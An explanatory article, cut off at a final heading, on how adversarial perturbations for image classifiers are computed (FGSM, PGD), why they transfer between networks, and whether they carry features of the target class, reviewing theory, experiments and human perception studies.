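# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between neural networks and carry features of the target class

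## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns images, where the change can be too slight for a person comparing the two pictures to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and reported that a perturbation computed on one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools a second network trained separately. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare adversarial examples without any access to the system under attack, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It is also relevant to what networks learn from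 data, since two networks that misclassify the same altered image presumably have something in common.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value at each pixel, and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. The network computes a score for every class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier geometrically, as dividing the space of all possible images into labelled regions. The decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that moves it across this boundary.

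Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its weights $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the network's output on image $x$ is from the label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. For each batch of images, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then shifts the weights to reduce the loss.

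An attacker can run nearly the same calculation, but keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for every colour value in the image. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would.

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Others use ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. The network is often a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. A ResNet also has shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. The number in names such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

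### Measuring and finding a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the colour values, the two common measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length. Limiting it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it allows every value to change, but only slightly. In either case, the attacker must keep the norm at or below a chosen number, ε.

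Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because perturbations of that size look like faint noise, if they are visible at all. Readers need both the norm and the image size to interpret an ε, because the same L∞ limit allows a greater L2 length in a larger image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, while the same limit allows a length of about 12 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

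The simplest way to find a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Near $x$, the loss behaves roughly like a straight-line function of the change:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \, [\nabla_x L]_i.$$

If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as its entry in the gradient. Hence

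$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

If three colour values have gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and the limit is 8 levels, the method changes them by +8, −8 and +8. The third value moves as far as the first, even though it hardly affects the loss, because an L∞ limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so moving the third value would leave less room to move the others. The best step is then the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

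Goodfellow and colleagues tested this one-step method on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits. This ε is much larger than 8/255, but they argued that it was fair for MNIST because the pixels are close to pure ink or pure background and people still read the altered digits easily.

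A single step relies on the gradient at $x$ remaining a good guide all the way out to distance ε, and it may not. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this procedure from a random point within the limit and made the case for it as the standard attack. It goes by the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. With $k$ counting the steps and $\alpha$ the step size, the update is

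$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. For an L2 limit, it means shrinking the perturbation back to length ε. In practice, the program also keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 levels with seven steps of 2 levels each. Without clipping, those steps could move a pixel 14 levels from its original value, which is beyond the limit.

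PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images to make it resistant, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but only 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

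So far the attacker has only pushed the loss of the correct class up, without caring which wrong answer comes out. That is an untargeted perturbation. For a targeted one, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$, the target class, and pushes its loss down:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, t))\big).$$

The targeted attack differs from the untargeted one in the label and the sign in front of α. Kurakin and colleagues used it because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class that the network rated least likely for each image, which led to more interesting mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Neither kind of attack is certain to succeed on any given image.

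### From one network to another

To test for transfer, a researcher computes a perturbation on one network, the source network, and gives the perturbed image to another, the receiving network, without further changes. (Papers usually call the first the surrogate and the second the target or victim model.) *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) distinguishes two outcomes. In untargeted transfer, the weaker outcome, the adversarial example changes both networks' predictions, perhaps to different wrong classes. In targeted transfer, the stronger outcome, both networks assign it the same wrong class.

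The transfer rate is the share of perturbations that succeed on the receiving network, but papers measure it over different sets of examples. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only the examples that fooled the source network, while the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses all the adversarial examples. The two rates are nearly equal when the attack almost always works on the source network, but can differ when it does not. The receiving network's error rate on clean or randomly altered images is also useful, because the perturbation may not be the cause of some of its mistakes.

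Szegedy and colleagues had already made such a comparison, using a method that predates those above. Given an image and a wrong label, their method searches for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes the network output that label. It made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a range of correctly classified photographs "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as the square root of the mean squared change in pixel values, was about 0.0065, or less than two levels out of 255. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06, made for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

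The transfer experiments used small MNIST networks without convolutions. In the first experiment, the networks were trained on the same images but differed in design. Perturbations computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images. Perturbations computed on the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Noise of size 0.1, which was larger than either set of perturbations, did not fool either network on any image.

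The second experiment tested whether the perturbations transferred because the networks had shared training images. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified.

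| Change to the test images | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation from A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Perturbation from B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Perturbation from C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Perturbation from A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
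| Perturbation from B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Perturbation from C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

At their original size, A's perturbations gave C an error rate of 5.9%, modestly above the 2.4% for noise. Enlarging them raised C's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size. Enlarging them plausibly helps because the search looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the source network, which moves the image just past that network's decision boundary, and C's boundary may lie a little further in the same direction. B's enlarged perturbations fooled C on 22% of images, even though the two networks shared neither a design nor any training images.

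These 2013 results come from small networks and handwritten digits. They count any wrong answer, so they don't show whether the receiving network gave the same wrong class as the source. Later work has confirmed untargeted transfer on far larger networks, but success rates vary widely. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) reports that one established attack computed on a ResNet-18 fooled another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, 90.4% of the time and the deeper ResNet-101 61.7% of the time. It fooled ViT-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, 30.4% of the time. Targeted transfer is much harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports average success rates against transformer-based networks of 0.6% to 2.8% for a baseline method and 1.0% to 7.7% for its own method.

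### Useful, robust and non-robust features

If separate networks fail on the same altered images, they may be relying on the same properties of the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, introduced the terms used in most of the later argument. They define a feature broadly, as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature could measure how furry something in the image is, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. To keep the formulas simple, they assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$.

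A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has done the worst that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

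The "inf" is the lowest value of $y \cdot f$ that any permitted perturbation can produce, taken separately for each image. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its second expectation is below zero, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

For example, suppose the task is to tell photographs of snowfields ($+1$) from night scenes ($-1$), with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and that every snowfield has an average brightness of 0.8 and every night scene 0.2. Average brightness can then be rescaled into a feature that equals $+1$ for snow and $-1$ for night, so its usefulness is 1. An adversary can shift the average by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which lowers the usefulness only to about 0.9, so brightness is a robust feature.

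Now suppose the snow photographs also carry a faint chequerboard pattern, with alternate pixels 2 levels lighter and 2 levels darker, and the night photographs carry the reverse pattern. A function that measures this pattern, rescaled, again gives $+1$ and $-1$, and its usefulness on clean images is also 1. But the adversary may move each pixel by up to 8 levels, so it can replace the pattern with its opposite at three times the strength, which takes the expectation to −3. This feature is useful and non-robust. If a left-tilting horizon is equally common in both classes, a feature that detects it has an expectation of zero and is not useful.

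Both definitions depend only on the data and the limit on perturbations, not on any network. If the adversary had been allowed to change each pixel by only 1 level, the chequerboard's usefulness under attack would have been 0.5, and it would have counted as robust. Whether trained networks rely on non-robust features, and whether perturbations consist of them, are experimental questions that are still in dispute. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit features of the data, while others exploit a separate weakness, sharp bends in the network's loss.

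Two questions remain. The first is why a perturbation computed on one network works on many others, including some trained on entirely different images. The second is what the perturbation contains. When a perturbation makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane, the added pattern looks like noise to a person. It may only exploit a flaw in that network, or it may contain something that really does distinguish aeroplanes from dogs.

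## How can a change too small to notice carry information about a class?

A change that is tiny at every pixel can have a large effect on a network because the network adds up thousands of inputs. If the pattern of changes matches the average difference between two classes, it also carries information about the target class, even though no single pixel identifies that class. Simple models show when this can happen. Measurements on trained networks and experiments with people provide more mixed evidence about what real perturbations contain.

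### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With two classes, it predicts one class when the score $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ is above a threshold and the other class when it is below. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, so the fast gradient sign method, used here to raise the score, adds $\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$ to each input. The score then rises by

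$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01, ε is 8/255, and each change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Both patterns change every value by 8 levels, but the one matched to the weights moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for larger images.

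Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", since the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even though the image contains much stronger ones. They trained a logistic regression model, a standard linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack on such networks as evidence that the linear argument applies to them too. They also found that training on images with random noise of the same size as the attack hardly made a network more resistant. The fast gradient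 sign method still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% after training without any. Random noise has an average effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum, so it rarely produces an image that is difficult for the network.

### Many weak clues

The calculation above works for any weights, including meaningless ones. Trained weights, however, reflect the data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a set of data in which a small perturbation is itself class information. In a simplified form of their model, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and 3,072 coordinates,

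$$x_i = 0.05\,y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent for each coordinate and has a standard deviation of 1. A single coordinate is almost worthless as a clue, since guessing the label from its sign gives the right answer only 52% of the time.

Adding up the coordinates strengthens the signal relative to the noise, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of coordinates and the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After division by √3,072, the sum has a mean of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 in the direction of the correct label and a noise level of 1. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds 2.77 in the opposite direction, so it classifies about 99.7% of examples correctly.

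An attacker then moves every coordinate towards the wrong class by 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. This changes the mean of each coordinate from 0.05$y$ to −0.05$y$, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.3%. Because 0.1 is exactly the difference between the two class means, a perturbed example of one class follows the same distribution as a genuine example of the other, and no classifier that sees only these coordinates could tell them apart.

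This sum is a useful non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. When the sum is rescaled to have variance one, its usefulness is 0.94 on clean data and −0.94 under attack.

The full model of Tsipras and colleagues has one more coordinate, which takes the value $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Its two values are so far apart that a change of 0.1 cannot turn one into the other. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier could rely on this coordinate alone and be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Ordinary training rewards the higher accuracy that the weak clues allow. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has an error rate of at most $e$ on clean data, its accuracy under this attack is at most

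$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

For $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution itself. They also noted that attacks would transfer, because classifiers trained on separate samples would all rely on the weak coordinates, and pushing all of those coordinates towards the wrong class would fool every classifier.

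Real pixels are not independent in this way, and the theorem does not show that photographs contain such clues. But Tsipras and colleagues found the expected pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST, where an ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while a robust one gave them none. They acknowledged that some of these weak correlations could be due to chance, because the number of training images was limited.

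### Distance in the data and distance in the image

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a related model in which the attacker has an L2 limit and the data vary more in some directions than in others. Each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The clouds have opposite means, $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. A classifier that learns these quantities correctly predicts

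$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*\big).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma_*$ gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little. A classifier that uses it in effect measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). But the attacker's perturbation is limited by its ordinary length, which treats all directions alike.

Suppose there are two directions. The class means are at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. Each mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint in both directions, so the directions are equally informative. The classifier's weights are the first class mean divided by the variances, which gives 1 and 10. A point at the first class mean has a score of 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker can bring that score down to zero by moving the point 2 in the first direction or only 0.2 in the second.

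Theorem 1 of the paper turns this mismatch into a formula. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a penalty for the length of the perturbation, and $C$ sets how severe it is. With $d$ dimensions, the attack raises the classifier's loss by

$$\text{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. A direction in which the data have variance $s$ contributes $(Cs/(Cs-1))^2$ to the trace. This is close to 1 when $s$ is large and rises steeply as $s$ falls towards $1/C$. For example, take $C$ = 2 and two directions whose variances add up to 2. If both variances are 1, the loss rises by 6. If they are 1.4 and 0.6, it rises by about 36. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions. In that case the data's own measure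 of distance and the attacker's differ only by a constant factor.

In the theorem, "vulnerability" means only the rise in a loss that measures how well the model fits the data, and the formula does not include the class means. A small move in a direction of low variance raises this loss a lot, but the direction carries class information only if the class means also differ along it, as they do in the example.

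In the weak-clues model, the change is hard to see because it is spread over 3,072 coordinates. Its L2 length is 5.5, while the noise in a typical example has a length of about 55. This differs from the mismatch that Theorem 1 measures, which is absent here because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Photographs could combine the two effects, since neighbouring pixels vary together and fine detail varies much less than overall brightness. Ilyas and colleagues also used their model to describe adversarial training, which makes the learned covariance more even across directions.

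### What a useful non-robust feature can look like

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructed such features from real images. He used linear features, which are weighted sums of pixels with weights $a$, scaled to variance one. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon \, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

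The first term is the usefulness on clean data. In the second, $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is how much the sum normally varies. For an L∞ limit, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. In the weak-clues example, the formula gives 0.94 − 1.88 = −0.94.

Goh then broke down the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs into their main patterns of variation, from broad blobs to fine textures. The fine patterns were less robust than the broad ones, but they were also less useful. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he took the ones below a certain level of robustness, gave each the sign that agreed with the labels and added them up. The result was a useful non-robust feature of the kind Tsipras and colleagues had described.

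Goh also exposed a weakness in the definition by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The mixture also counted as useful and non-robust. For example, let $b$ be the average brightness that separates snowfields (+1) from night scenes (−1), and let $u$ be pure noise with variance one that an attacker can shift by 3. The feature $(b+u)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of 0.71, which comes from the brightness. An attacker can lower this to about −1.4 by shifting $u$ alone, which flips the feature without adding anything that resembles a night scene.

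In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that their training experiments rule them out as the whole explanation. In one experiment, they assigned each class a wrong class, perturbed images of each class towards the wrong one, and trained a new network with the wrong classes as labels. If the perturbations had altered only useless patterns, the robust features would still have belonged to the original classes, and the new network would have learned to connect them with the wrong labels and failed on clean images. It did not fail. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases, although the definition does not.

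### Does a larger image make a network more vulnerable?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the linear argument. They pointed out that the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score itself. If the pixels and weights keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

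They tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the perturbations were no harder to see in the large images, even though those had 51 times as many pixels.

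The weak-clues model helps show how far this objection applies. Each coordinate there contributes 0.05 to the score on average, and the attack changes each one by ε, so ε must exceed 0.05 to push a typical example across the decision boundary, whether there are a hundred coordinates or a million. Enlarging a digit is similar, because the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. But if the extra coordinates bring independent evidence, a classifier can reach the same accuracy with weaker clues, and relying on those clues makes it more fragile. According to Tsipras and colleagues, a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$ per coordinate is enough for more than 99% accuracy. That is 0.107 with 784 coordinates and 0.015 with 40,000, and the change needed to reverse the clues shrinks in the same proportion.

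The ratio also changes when the contributions to the ordinary score largely cancel. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for untrained networks. Each network has one hidden layer of $k$ units. Every unit takes a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs, using a random weight vector of length about 1, and applies the activation function. The network gives each unit's result a random sign, adds the results and divides the total by $\sqrt{k}$. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. With high probability, the output has a size of around 1, because the random contributions mostly cancel. The gradient also has a length of around 1, and it hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, so the network is nearly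 linear over a wide region. A single step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign. Ignoring the constants in the theorem, the step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, or around 2% for 3,072 inputs.

The result holds for smooth activation functions and for the ReLU, provided the number of units $k$ does not grow exponentially with $d$. For the ReLU, $k$ must also be somewhat larger than $d$. Bubeck and colleagues left open exponentially wide networks and a small range of ReLU networks with $k$ close to $d$. For networks with more layers, they offered experiments but no proof. A random network has not been trained on any data, so its adversarial perturbations cannot contain features of a class. Near-linearity can produce adversarial examples by itself, so their existence alone is not evidence for the feature account.

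Experiments on trained networks give more direct evidence that attacks behave as the linear argument predicts. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random subset of the inputs. If the score is linear and the attack has an L∞ limit, the shift in the score is proportional to ε times the number of inputs the attack can change, so halving that number should have the same effect as halving ε. With an L2 limit, cutting the number to a quarter should have the same effect as halving ε. Success rates followed these rules closely for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This does not answer Tanay and Griffin, since Godfrey and colleagues kept the image size fixed and varied only the part under attack. But the results suggest that trained networks are close enough to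 linear for small changes to add up as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. They made 100-by-100-pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a black-sided image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it equally far beyond the boundary turned that half white, so a person would also assign the image to the other class. Although the classifier was linear, the only feature it could use was a robust one.

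They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies at a small angle to the data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and we can picture that part as a thin sheet. A boundary that cuts straight through the sheet separates the classes well and stays far from most images. A boundary that crosses the sheet along the same line but is tilted almost parallel to it also separates the classes, but most images are then close to the boundary in a direction that leads off the sheet.

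Tanay and Griffin measured a boundary's tilt by its deviation angle, which is the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a reference classifier that assigns each image to the nearer of the two class averages. They then calculated how many points change class when a boundary tilts towards a direction of low variance. For a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in the main direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predictions for only 0.2% of points, which a test on clean images would barely detect. Yet the tilt brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary.

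This resembles the model of Ilyas and colleagues, which also depends on directions of low variance. In the two-direction example above, the best classifier has a deviation angle of 79 degrees. It classifies 92% of points correctly, compared with 84% for the nearest-average classifier, because the low-variance direction contains evidence about the class. Tanay and Griffin recognised that higher accuracy can come with adversarial examples in this way. But they argued that overfitting the training data can also tilt a boundary further than accuracy requires. They found that this happened in linear classifiers when regularisation, the penalty on large weights, was too weak. The low-variance direction may then be unrelated to the difference between the classes, in which case a perturbation along it would carry no information about the target class.

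So a tilted boundary is compatible with either view of what perturbations contain. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have causes other than non-robust features, and cite Tanay and Griffin's account as one possibility. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance.

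Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the weights of linear classifiers for 3s and 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, so a perturbation along those weights visibly resembles the difference between the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues had judged a similar pattern unrecognisable. Such a perturbation is close to a weighted sum of training images. Perturbations for deep ImageNet networks look like noise, and we can't tell from the linear examples what they contain.

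### Examining perturbations from trained networks

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed images and perturbations separately into VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and recorded its logits, the 1,000 class scores before the softmax. They also fed in the sum of an image and a perturbation, and calculated how closely its logits correlated with those of each part alone. A correlation near 1 means that the part largely determines the network's response to the sum.

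They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, the result had a correlation of 0.91 with the original.

The results for perturbations depended on how the attacker had made them. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on most images. When Zhang and colleagues added one with the target class "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph, so the pattern acted as a strong feature by itself. They also used PGD to compute an ordinary perturbation for one particular image. Its logits correlated only weakly with those of the sum, much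 as those of random noise would, but it still changed the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such perturbations form features of the target class only in combination with the image they were computed for.

This limits how literally one can take the claim that perturbations "contain" features, because most experiments on the subject use perturbations made for individual images. It also limits the linear argument, because in a fully linear network a perturbation would have the same effect with or without the image. However, a perturbation by itself is a nearly uniform picture unlike any photograph, so a network's weak response to it does not prove that the pattern lacks information about the class.

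Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for class information by averaging perturbations over many networks, because they suspected that each network adds its own noise and that averaging would cancel it. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they computed untargeted perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged all 2,700. They reversed the sign of the result and rescaled it for viewing. Twelve people who saw only these patterns picked the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 5%. VGG16, which was not used to make the patterns, classified 56% of them correctly. Its accuracy on perturbations from a single network was 5.5%, close to chance.

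The averaged patterns were also effective attacks. With every pixel changed by 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it to 63.3%. But people mainly recognised the original class in them. Because the sign had been reversed, the perturbation itself was a faint negative of the object and partly cancelled it. Menn and colleagues called this "masking". They found new features of another class mostly in targeted attacks, and these features varied more between networks. Removing evidence for one class is the same as adding evidence for another when there are only two classes, but not when there are 1,000, so masking is weaker support for the idea that perturbations carry features of the target class.

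### Do the same perturbations influence people?

If perturbations contain real statistical features of a class, human vision might respond to them slightly as well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed targeted perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the edges of the image as the human eye does. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, too briefly to inspect it, followed by a series of random patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, a noticeable amount. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which kept its overall strength and texture but broke its alignment with the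 picture.

They found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). The standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, was 0.66, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

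That result may have a simpler explanation, which is that a perturbation aligned with a cat hides the parts that make it look like a cat, without making it look like a dog. In a test by Veerabadran and colleagues, people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made errors 13.5% of the time with the perturbation, compared with 8.9% with the control, so obscured detail may explain some of the effect.

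They therefore ran three more experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Bias towards the version that networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own class, or away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
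| Perturbed towards another class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the bias above chance, in percentage points. The bias appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. The comparison between two wrong classes is the most informative. Participants saw two versions of a photograph of some other object, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and one towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Loss of detail would affect both versions, so it cannot easily explain why participants tended to choose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about.

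Experiments that offer people only a few possible answers call for caution. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell to near chance under stricter controls. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The side-by-side design removes one source of such guesses, since both versions come from the same photograph, but the perturbations may still differ in faint colours or textures that people associate with a class. Those cues would still be information about the class, though their effect on people is very weak. A bias of 5 to 7 points means that people choose the predicted version about 56% of the time, whereas the same kind of perturbation can completely change a network's answer.

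## Can a network learn the classes from perturbations alone?

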